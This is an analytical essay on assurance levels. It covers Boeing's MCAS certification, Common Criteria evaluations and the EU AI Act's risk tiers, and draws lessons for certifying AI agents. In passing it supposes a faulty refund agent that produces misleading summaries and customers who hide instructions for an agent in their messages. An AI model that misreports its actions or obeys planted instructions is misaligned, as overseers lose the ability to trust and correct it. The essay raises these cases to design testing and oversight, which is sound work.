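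Accounts differ on whether Boeing redid the hazard assessment. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator after the change and that the classification stayed the same. The House committee found that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system or analyse single and multiple failures. The SCSC Newsletter (2021), published by a club for safety engineers, likewise reports that Boeing ran no further simulator tests of the hazards because it considered them less serious at low speed. None of the three accounts describes a new analysis of what a failed sensor would do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety documents as MCAS changed.

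### Reliance on one sensor

The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between them from flight to flight. According to the House committee, Boeing's assessment did not rate the hazard as serious enough to require redundancy. The sensors sit outside the fuselage near the nose, where birds and boarding bridges can damage them. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment, a figure the committee cites. Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the column.

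Some Boeing engineers saw the danger. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had countered the pilot's corrections, another wrote that a pilot who fought it could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider this a safety issue. A third wrongly believed that MCAS would shut down immediately if its data were faulty. Participants in a review meeting that month decided against a redesign. Boeing later said its experts had expected crews to manage the problem with well-understood techniques.

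In both crashes, the left sensor gave a false reading, about 20 degrees higher than the right sensor's on Lion Air flight 610 and 59 degrees higher on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft had survived the same fault on its previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew how to stop it. The Ethiopian crew appear to have cut the stabiliser's power, as Boeing had assumed pilots would, but by then they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Flight data suggest that the power was back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

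### What the FAA knew, and who approved

Boeing wanted pilots of the earlier 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Minutes of a June 2013 meeting record a warning that if staff emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The staff agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. In 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

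Boeing denies that it hid the redesign. It told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA about the low-speed version and that FAA staff had observed it on test flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes but the engineers responsible for certification did not, as Courthouse News reports. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the changes.

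Selected Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. It had at first reserved the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, which gave Boeing employees the final power to approve both. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

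In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who represented the FAA perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor was one of these representatives, and the House committee found that the concerns did not reach the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered delegation, which most aviation authorities use, compatible with safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, and a shortage of specialists may have contributed.

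### Concealment or a flawed process

Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report and blamed production pressure, concealment and a regulator that had become too close to Boeing. Two months earlier, the committee's senior Republicans had taken a milder view, saying in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020) that the FAA had followed its process but that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate the assumptions. The NTSB focuses on those assumptions and notes that FAA guidance permitted them.

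The Department of Transportation inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), supports part of each account. The FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the process did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The FAA's draft review after that crash found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breach of the rules. Even so, the FAA's acting head told Congress in May 2019 that MCAS seemed safety-critical to him.

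The evidence of concealment is strong for the 2013 plan and weaker for the redesign, which some FAA staff had seen. The finding that Boeing followed the process is at least as worrying for anyone designing a scheme of assurance levels, because it means a company can arrive at the wrong level without breaking a rule.

### Repairs to the aircraft and the rules

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 under its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's new simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA called several of the allegations in their report unsubstantiated.

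In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path without a pilot's command, and the FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The FAA may not delegate the review of a safety assessment for critical design features until it has validated the assumptions about human behaviour.

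In August 2024, the FAA issued a rule, *System Safety Assessments*, that updated the requirements for airliners. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to hurry, because a working group had recommended the update in 2001 and manufacturers could still use outdated guidance. The rule sets consistent limits for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures and adds requirements for hidden faults that become dangerous when combined with a later one. A manufacturer can still put a failure in the wrong class, so the rule depends on somebody challenging the classification.

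Delegation remains contentious. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported on Boeing's delegated authority and safety culture. It found that managers could still retaliate against Boeing's representatives through pay and the order of layoffs, although Boeing had reorganised the representatives' management to protect them from interference. In September 2025 the FAA nonetheless let Boeing resume issuing some of the airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open in June 2026. One concerns the Changed Product Rule, which lets a manufacturer limit the review of a modified aircraft mainly to the parts that the changes affect. The international team had found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

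### Applying the case to agents

An agent's powers can grow even more easily than those of MCAS. The bank in the earlier example could give its agent about the same fourfold increase by changing one number, raising the refund limit from $500 to $2,000. Such a change should trigger a new decision about the agent's level, and the team that wants the change should not decide whether it is significant. The software that grants permissions could block any increase until somebody has reconfirmed the level. That review has to cover the agent's existing powers too. An agent that can edit customers' account details may be fairly harmless until it can also issue refunds, which would let it send money to anyone.

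Many companies rely on an employee to stop a faulty agent, just as Boeing relied on pilots and car makers rely on drivers when they rate controllability. The bank can test whether its staff would stop one by inserting bad refunds into an ordinary working day, without warning and with the misleading summaries that a real failure would produce. GAMA (2023), an aircraft makers' association, lists pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots as topics for reform, and the bank should also test its ordinary staff rather than its best engineers. It should pay particular attention to slow responses. If a faulty agent issues one refund a second, an employee who takes a minute to stop it lets through 60 refunds, compared with four for someone who takes four seconds. Until staff pass such tests, the agent's level should reflect the harm it could do if nobody intervened. Many agents would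 start at a high level, but the bank could lower it by showing that staff stop the agent in time or by capping refunds in ordinary code.

The case is also evidence against letting the developer's own staff make the final decision, even though they may know the most. A Boeing engineer asked about the single sensor nearly three years before the first crash, but put the question to colleagues working to the same schedule. Engineers at an AI company will often be the first to notice an agent's weaknesses, so whoever assigns the level needs to hear from them directly and know enough to follow up. An independent body that read only the developer's summary could misjudge an agent as the FAA misjudged MCAS.

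## Common Criteria: high levels on a scope the vendor chose

The FAA left much of the examination of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff. Governments that buy secure computer products rely instead on outside laboratories, under an international standard called the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408). The laboratories can examine a product in great detail, and a government office normally reviews their work. But for much of the standard's history, the vendor has decided which part of the product the laboratory examines, what kind of attacker it considers and how thorough the examination is.

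### The parts of an evaluation

The Common Criteria grew out of the Orange Book, which the US Defense Department published in the 1980s. Government engineers did the Orange Book evaluations, according to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*. A vendor needed a government sponsor and often waited two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market. European governments let commercial laboratories do the less demanding evaluations, at the vendor's expense and under government supervision. The Common Criteria merged the American, European and Canadian rules and kept the commercial laboratories.

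Suppose a vendor wants a certificate for its firewall, a device that filters network traffic. The part that the laboratory will examine is called the target of evaluation. The vendor describes it in a security target, which lists its security functions, the threats they should resist and the assumptions about its surroundings. A protection profile is a reusable set of requirements for a category of products, such as firewalls. A government, a group of buyers or an industry body may write one, and the vendor may declare that its security target conforms to it.

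The vendor then chooses and pays a laboratory, which compares the product with the security target. A national scheme, such as the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) in the United States, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The scheme publishes the security target and a summary report, but not the laboratory's full evaluation report.

Patel (2026), a former evaluator, stresses in the review *SoK* that a certificate covers only one version of the product in one configuration. A vendor can also declare that something outside the target, such as a company's central login server, will check passwords, and the laboratory then assumes that it does. One such declaration may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate.

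The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs):

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Evaluators test the security functions and check for publicly known flaws |
| EAL2 | The vendor supplies a basic design and its own test results, and evaluators look for new weaknesses |
| EAL3 | The vendor tests more thoroughly and secures its development site |
| EAL4 | The vendor supplies a detailed design and source code, and evaluators examine a sample of the code |
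| EAL5 | The vendor describes the design in a more precise notation, and evaluators try stronger attacks |
| EAL6 | The vendor adds a mathematical model of the security rules, and evaluators try the strongest attacks |
| EAL7 | The vendor specifies the design mathematically, and evaluators repeat all of its tests |

A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means that the vendor has added individual requirements to the package, usually from a higher level.

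### A level without a hazard analysis

Like other assurance levels, an EAL grades how thoroughly a product was examined, although people often read it as a grade for security. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) points out that products at the same level can have different security functions, so a product with a higher level may be less secure for a given use than one with a lower level. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the computer scientist Shapiro gives the example of a buyer who needs software that paints the screen black. A program that very reliably paints it red could still earn EAL4.

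According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, the vendor also names the level it wants in the security target. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) describes a second route, protection profiles, through which a buyer can ask for a particular degree of confidence. Neither route requires anyone to estimate how much harm a failure would do, so a bakery and a weapons laboratory can buy the same EAL4 firewall. The owner of a fuel depot, by contrast, must make that estimate before choosing a SIL.

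The vendor of a general-purpose firewall doesn't know where it will be used, so only the buyer can match the product to the danger. But the US government did not always require a match. From July 2002 it required evaluated products for systems that handle classified information or intelligence work. An evaluation could satisfy the policy by showing either that the product met the user's needs or merely that it performed as the vendor claimed. The committee behind the policy told agencies to read the security target before buying.

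### Windows 2000 and the friendly users

In October 2002 Microsoft announced an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 and promoted it heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The evaluators used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, with some additions. That profile is meant for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" and to protect against accidental or casual attempts to breach security. It does not cover determined, well-funded attackers and does not fully address malicious developers or administrators.

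Shapiro explained in plain English that this meant keeping the computer off the internet, not using e-mail, and installing software only from developers the user trusts completely. The certificate was evidence that Windows could protect cooperative users from one another's mistakes, but it gave no assurance against a competent hacker on the internet. A higher assurance level would only have made buyers more confident that Windows met requirements that were too weak for them.

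At EAL4, evaluators must run independent tests, search for vulnerabilities and examine a sample of the source code, though they can leave most of the code unread. Shapiro therefore goes too far in claiming that EAL4 does not require them to examine the software at all. Shapiro was also developing a rival operating system, but concedes that no fuller profile for operating systems existed at the time and that commercial Unix-like systems were no better.

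*On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) defended the standard, arguing that profiles are optional and take a lot of work to write, and that people tend to overstate what an EAL implies about security. That is true, but the official wording contributed to the misunderstanding. The profile describes its setting as having "a moderate level of risk", a phrase that *Re: Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002) called very unfortunate. A buyer had to read the assumptions to discover that "moderate" excluded hostile users.

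Other vendors narrowed what was evaluated. Anderson and Fuloria report that Microsoft had its earlier Windows NT evaluated for workstations without disks, which could do little more than display programs running elsewhere. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera whose security target treated the local network as trustworthy, so the laboratory probably never tested the network connection. GAO noted that if evaluators find a flaw in a feature, the vendor can remove the feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

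Certifiers sometimes object to the scope a vendor chose. Patel quotes the revision history of one published security target, in which the vendor "expanded the TOE boundary" (the boundary of the target of evaluation) after comments from the certifier. But certifiers judge whether the scope is clear and consistent, which a narrow scope can be.

### Who pays and who bears the loss

Anderson and Fuloria trace many of these failures to incentives. If one party protects a system and another pays when it fails, the first party won't work hard enough to protect it. A certificate can make this worse by giving the first party an argument for refusing to pay.

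Their main example is the terminal where shoppers in Britain enter their bank card PIN. The banking industry wrote a protection profile for these terminals, under which tampering with a single one should cost a criminal at least $25,000. Researchers then tested the two most common models and found them trivial to compromise. Patel reports that one terminal could be compromised with a paperclip through a small hole in the case.

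The industry had described the terminals as "Common Criteria Evaluated". GCHQ, the British agency responsible for the scheme, replied that nobody had certified them. A licensed laboratory had examined them against the banks' profile, but the banks' trade association had kept the results and the laboratory's name confidential, so GCHQ never reviewed the work. Meanwhile, banks told customers who reported fraud that they must have been careless or complicit, because somebody had used their PIN. British card fraud rose by half in three years. Anderson and Fuloria blame the shift in liability, although the rise could have had other causes.

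The case is weaker evidence against full certification, which would have involved a government review and a public report. But Anderson and Fuloria found problems with full certification too. Vendors can seek out a lenient laboratory. National authorities are supposed to prevent this by supervising the laboratories they license, but Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, no matter how many flaws later turned up in products it had passed.

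Governments may also have reasons of their own not to intervene. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany thought a French proposal for digital tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours, was insecure. French officials wrote a profile that suited French industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain accepted the result. Rejecting it would have discredited a laboratory that Britain itself had licensed.

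### What an evaluation costs

In the 2000s, US laboratories said an EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months. EAL4 cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. Vendors new to the process also had to write the documents before testing could begin, which GAO reported took about six months on average.

More recent estimates are no lower. Janovsky and colleagues estimate that certification takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and Patel gives a similar range in 2026. The price depends on the scope as well as the level, so a vendor can save money on a higher level by leaving parts of the product out, and buyers who compare only the levels reward vendors for doing so.

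Delays in evaluation can also leave buyers with outdated products. Of 18 US agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten told GAO that the products on the approved list were not the most current versions. The vendor may already have fixed security flaws in a newer version that has no certificate. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), the head of product certification at the security company Symantec said, "We're just going through the motions."

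### Whether higher levels mean fewer flaws

For years nobody measured whether evaluations made products safer. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said evaluations had improved how they developed products. But NIAP had never collected the laboratories' findings, because confidentiality agreements with the vendors prevented it.

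Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 certificates and matched the products to the US government's public database of software vulnerabilities. They computed rank correlations between a product's assurance level and the number or severity of the flaws that became public while its certificate was valid. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher level always went with fewer or milder flaws, and 0 would mean no relationship.

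| | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL as a whole | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Configuration management | −0.08 | −0.35 |

The figure of −0.02 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so products with higher EALs did not have noticeably fewer known flaws. Their flaws were somewhat less severe, but a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity ranks.

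Neither result shows whether deeper examination works. Researchers may look harder for flaws in important products, which would hide a real benefit. The flaws may be milder because of the kinds of products vendors submit at high levels. The matching software was right about 89% of the time, and it also counted flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory had never examined. Janovsky and colleagues defend counting those flaws, arguing that buyers expect a certificate to cover the whole product.

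They also left out smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the public database. *Chain of trust* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, puts smart cards at 32% of all certificates. Many of the products certified at the highest levels are smart cards and their chips, so the statistics omit much of the top of the scale.

Two discoveries in chips made by the German company Infineon partly fill that gap. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that an Infineon software library generated weak encryption keys. At a common key length, an attacker could compute a chip's private key from its public key with $20,000 to $40,000 of computing time, without touching the device. Devices with the flaw had held EAL5+ certificates since at least 2012. The researchers found the flaw by studying the statistics of many keys, without taking a chip apart.

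Certificates did not help much in tracing which products were affected. The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, and in June an Austrian organisation warned EU governments about two affected products. Estonia, whose national identity cards used a different Infineon chip with the same library, did not learn of the problem until September, shortly before an election with online voting. Janovsky and colleagues later found 16 certificates that matched the published flaw and another 119 that referred to those 16.

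*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a different flaw in Infineon's library. The time the chip took for one calculation depended on secret data, so someone holding the device could measure that time and copy the key. The flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations, all at the top two of the standard's five grades of vulnerability analysis. If each evaluation had independently had even a 5% chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been less than 2%. The evaluations were evidently far from independent. A likely reason, according to Roche, is that researchers had until then considered this type of calculation safe.

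EUCLEAK does not prove that the evaluations were worthless. Roche needed expensive equipment and worked on the attack intermittently for two years. Roche still advises people to keep using the affected security keys rather than none. After Infineon updated its software, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (also abbreviated BSI) recertified three of the company's security chips, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. But repeating an evaluation adds little assurance if every evaluator would miss the same flaws.

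### Three repairs

The United States gave up EALs. Under NIAP's current rule, called exact conformance, a vendor must meet the official profile for its type of product, "no more and no less", in Patel's words. A firewall maker can no longer pick a convenient set of requirements, and buyers can compare two firewalls because both went through the same tests. The tests are also concrete. For example, evaluators check whether a device rejects forged credentials by sending it some.

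Exact conformance gives vendors less flexibility. If a profile requires a device to store its own activity log and the device has no storage, the vendor has to redesign it or give up. Some profiles describe a self-contained device, which doesn't suit a program that runs on somebody else's computer. Evaluations are also shallower, because most US profiles require little design documentation or source code, and a vendor that would welcome a deeper examination gets no credit for it. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria includes exact conformance as an option for everyone.

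The second repair limited how far countries must trust one another's certificates. In 2006, members of the international recognition arrangement accepted certificates from abroad up to EAL4. Since 2014 they have accepted them only up to EAL2, unless the product conforms to a profile that the members developed together, which can go as high as EAL4. This protects buyers from relying on a foreign laboratory's judgement where judgement matters most. But a vendor with an EAL4 certificate and no shared profile has to persuade each foreign government separately or settle for recognition at EAL2.

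The European Union, by contrast, built a common scheme that also covers deep evaluations. The scheme, EUCC, went live on 27 February 2025, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* reports that the older national schemes in the EU have not been allowed to issue new certificates since March 2026. EUCC's two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on the grade of vulnerability analysis.

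The European Commission's *cybersecurity certification framework* describes the EU's assurance levels as proportionate to the risk of the intended use, meaning the probability and impact of an accident. In practice, the vendor usually still applies for the level it wants. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) explains that certification stays voluntary unless EU or national law requires it.

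Two levels are easier to understand than seven, but they hide differences. "High" covers the top three of the five grades of vulnerability analysis, so a buyer must read the certificate to learn how strong an attacker the evaluators imitated. EUCC also normally reserves the top two grades for product categories, such as smart cards, that have agreed methods or profiles, so a vendor of a new kind of product may be unable to get the most thorough examination even if it is willing to pay.

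The vendor still pays the examiners, and the laboratory that evaluates a product can belong to the same company as the body that certifies it. Private companies may now issue certificates, and the certification body of one, atsec, has approved two of atsec's own laboratories to work with it, although each laboratory also needs accreditation and authorisation in its own country. In April 2026 the national accreditation bodies planned a workshop with the EU's cybersecurity agency because they had had several problems accrediting laboratories, according to European Accreditation's *Workshop on Regulation (EU) 2024/482*. In its January 2026 proposal to revise the underlying law, the European Commission called the implementation of the wider certification framework "stalled".

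### A profile for refund agents

Buyers of AI agents could start with the approach the United States eventually adopted and use a common profile for each type of agent. For example, several banks might write one for agents that issue refunds. The profile would include all of the agent's accounts, tools and permissions in the target of evaluation, so a vendor could not exclude the payment system. It would assume that some customers lie and that some hide instructions for the agent in their messages. The depth of the examination would depend on the largest loss the agent could cause, whereas an EAL does not.

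Anderson and Fuloria recommend something similar for industrial control systems. The owners of power stations and refineries should drive certification because they bear much of the loss from an attack and know their plants. But banks also wrote the profile for the PIN terminals, and buyers write a good profile only if they have reason to care. A bank that can blame its customers for a wrong refund has little reason to pay for a strict profile. Either the law has to make the bank liable, or the people who would lose the money need a say in the profile.

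Frequent changes are a harder problem. The Common Criteria already work badly for operating systems that get monthly security updates, and a vendor may change an agent's model or instructions more often than that. Janovsky and colleagues propose automating at least some of the tests and publishing the results. A bank could then rerun the automated tests after every change. Over time, a fixed set of tests would develop blind spots like the one behind EUCLEAK, so the bank would also need new attacks from people who had not written the tests. Because many agents run on the same few models, each certificate should also name the exact model and version. When someone finds a flaw in a model, every bank that depends on it could then find out the same day, rather than months later as Estonia did.

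## The EU AI Act: a tier set by intended use

Vendors under the Common Criteria could choose which part of a product a laboratory examined. The EU's AI Act gives sellers a different kind of influence, because an AI system's risk tier depends mainly on what the seller says it is for. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market under its own name the provider. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament updates.

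### The tiers and their dates

| Tier | How a system gets there | What follows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | It serves a practice listed in Article 5, such as reading employees' emotions at work without a medical or safety reason | Nobody may sell or use it for that practice | February 2025 for most bans |
| High-risk, products | It is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside check | Risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, tests of accuracy and security | 2 August 2028 |
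| High-risk, listed uses | Its purpose is on the list in Annex III | The same | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency | It talks to people or generates content, for example | People must learn that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| The rest | None of the above | Almost nothing | – |

The tiers can overlap, so a high-risk chatbot must also identify itself as AI. General-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, have separate rules that depend on the model's capabilities. An agent can therefore run on a strictly regulated model and still be in the lowest tier for systems.

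The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date may also keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An agent would probably lose this exemption much sooner than a lift would, at least if replacing the agent's underlying model counts as a significant change.

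### How the stated purpose sets the tier

Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services, and lists specific uses within each. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The evidence for that purpose is the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation.

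The same technique can therefore fall into different tiers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two examples of systems that compare CVs with vacancies. An employment agency's system that ranks candidates is high-risk, but a system that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is not, because the jobseeker controls it and it plays no part in the employer's selection.

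A provider cannot lower a system's tier simply by having a person approve its output. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems and doesn't accept it as a reason to leave the tier. Boeing, by contrast, rated MCAS on the assumption that pilots would rescue the aircraft. The tasks a person keeps can still affect whether the system qualifies for an exemption.

Under Article 7, the Commission weighs severity, reversibility and autonomy when it considers adding a use to the list of high-risk uses. The provider then only has to check whether its system's intended purpose is on the list. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

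The stated purpose matters less for products. A part counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus excluded parts that serve only convenience, efficiency and similar aims, unless their failure would be dangerous.

### Taking a listed system out of the high-risk tier

A provider whose system has a listed use may still declare it not high-risk under Article 6(3), an exemption that does not extend to the product route. The system has to meet one of four conditions. The European Commission illustrates them with cases like these:

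| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Writing a job description from tasks and skills that a recruiter supplied | Working out which skills the job requires |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Offering a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking anonymised hiring records for bias | Deriving criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
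| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The draft guidelines interpret the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The guidelines also require that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider does not have to estimate how likely or serious a harm would be.

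A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work. Predicting which applicants will do well is profiling, but grouping them by age may not be. The rule also covers people other than applicants, so a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses the exemption if it evaluates the recruiters who made them.

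A provider might try to avoid the tier by splitting a hiring system into harmless-looking modules that separately extract data, compare it and sort the results. The European Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision, and would apply the same principle to agents. But the draft is inconsistent about how broadly the principle applies to agents. One paragraph covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, while another seems to deny the exemption to any system that forms part of an agentic one. The first, narrower version is more sensible, because a tool that schedules job interviews, which the draft exempts, doesn't become more dangerous when an agent does the scheduling.

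Under Article 6(4), the provider must write down its assessment before selling the system or putting it into service. The record should describe the intended purpose and the listed use, say which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. Nobody has to approve the record, though authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

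The Omnibus left the four conditions, the profiling rule and the written assessment unchanged. The Commission had proposed in 2025 to abolish the registration duty, but the European Parliament and Council kept it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They did shorten the entry, which no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons or list the countries where the system is available. This reduces providers' work only slightly, because they must write down their reasons anyway. Trade unions and researchers lose more, because they can see which condition a provider relies on but not the reasons that would reveal a weak claim.

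### How authorities can reclassify and fine

Article 80 lets market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules, challenge a provider's claim to the exemption. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt the claim evaluates the system against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and may set a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

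The provider also faces a fine if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to escape the rules. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this lower cap to somewhat larger companies.

A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time pays no fine under Article 80. This is fair while the rules are unclear, but it gives providers a reason to wait. If compliance would cost €200,000 and a provider sees a 10% chance that an authority will challenge its exemption, waiting for a challenge costs only €20,000 on average, unless the authority can also prove intent. A plausible written assessment makes intent harder to prove.

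The database also misses some systems, because a provider registers an exemption only if it accepts that its system has a listed use. If it decides that the use is not listed, it needs neither the written assessment nor the registration. The provider of a borderline system therefore has a reason to describe its use as unlisted instead of claiming an exemption. Authorities can investigate such systems under their general powers, but they have to find them without the database.

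A provider unsure of a system's classification can ask the authorities or the Commission's service desk. Unlike EU medical-device law, the Act has no formal procedure for settling a disputed classification before sale.

The authority is often the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. With some exceptions, it supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, including many of the agents that leading AI companies sell. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National authorities supervise most other providers and can ask the AI Office to look into a case, in which event the Office must say within four months whether it will act. Since the classification rules do not apply until December 2027, nobody has yet seen how strictly authorities will use Article 80, though New York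 and Canada have some experience with self-classification.

### Who examines a high-risk system

Most of the listed high-risk systems do not need an outside examiner. In seven of the eight areas, the provider uses internal control, which means it checks its own system and documentation against the requirements and signs a declaration. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a notified body, which is an independent organisation approved by a national authority, but providers of these systems can also choose internal control if they have fully applied the official standards.

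Manufacturers of regulated products follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, which often involves a notified body. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. For a product with high-risk AI, they keep this option only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements.

The Omnibus usefully changed who chooses the examiner for systems under the AI Office's supervision. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and entrusts the work to a notified body, which the provider pays. This makes it harder to shop for a lenient examiner, as vendors could under the Common Criteria. The European Parliament and Council also included agentic AI among the technologies for which notified bodies can seek approval. Neither change helps with an agent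 that screens job applicants, because employment systems need no outside assessment. The agent's tier determines how much evidence its provider must produce, but only the provider has to examine that evidence before sale.

### An office agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a software company sells an agent that reads e-mail, edits documents and browses the web. A supermarket chain connects it to the mailbox for job applications and tells it to pick the best ten of 400 candidates. Evaluating candidates is a listed use, and it involves profiling, so the exemption is not available. Who has to comply depends largely on what the software company wrote:

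| The software company's materials | Tier when sold | Provider of the screening system |
|---|---|---|
| "For any office task", with no exclusions | High-risk | The software company |
| The terms exclude hiring, but an advertisement shows the agent ranking CVs | High-risk | The software company |
| All materials clearly exclude hiring and other high-risk uses | Not high-risk | The supermarket chain, if it has changed the purpose |

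As the first row shows, the European Commission would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Hiring is a feasible and foreseeable use of a capable office agent, so without a consistent exclusion the agent would be high-risk even if no customer ever used it for hiring. Most developers will therefore probably write exclusions.

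If the exclusion is consistent, responsibility can move to the customer. As the European Commission's *Article 25* summarises, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The supermarket chain would then have to document and test an agent it did not build and whose model it probably cannot inspect.

Under the Omnibus, the original provider in such a case must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, and it can be fined for refusing. But this duty disappears if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single well-drafted exclusion can thus keep the software company out of the high-risk tier and free it from helping the customer. The opt-out does not mention another paragraph of Article 25, which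 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The customer might be able to rely on that paragraph, although a supplier that has prohibited the use has little reason to sign.

This result is defensible because the exclusion gives the chain a reason to buy a dedicated hiring product, whose provider has accepted the high-risk duties and designed for them. That works if the chain's managers make a deliberate purchase, but less well if a busy store manager pastes a pile of CVs into the office agent they already have.

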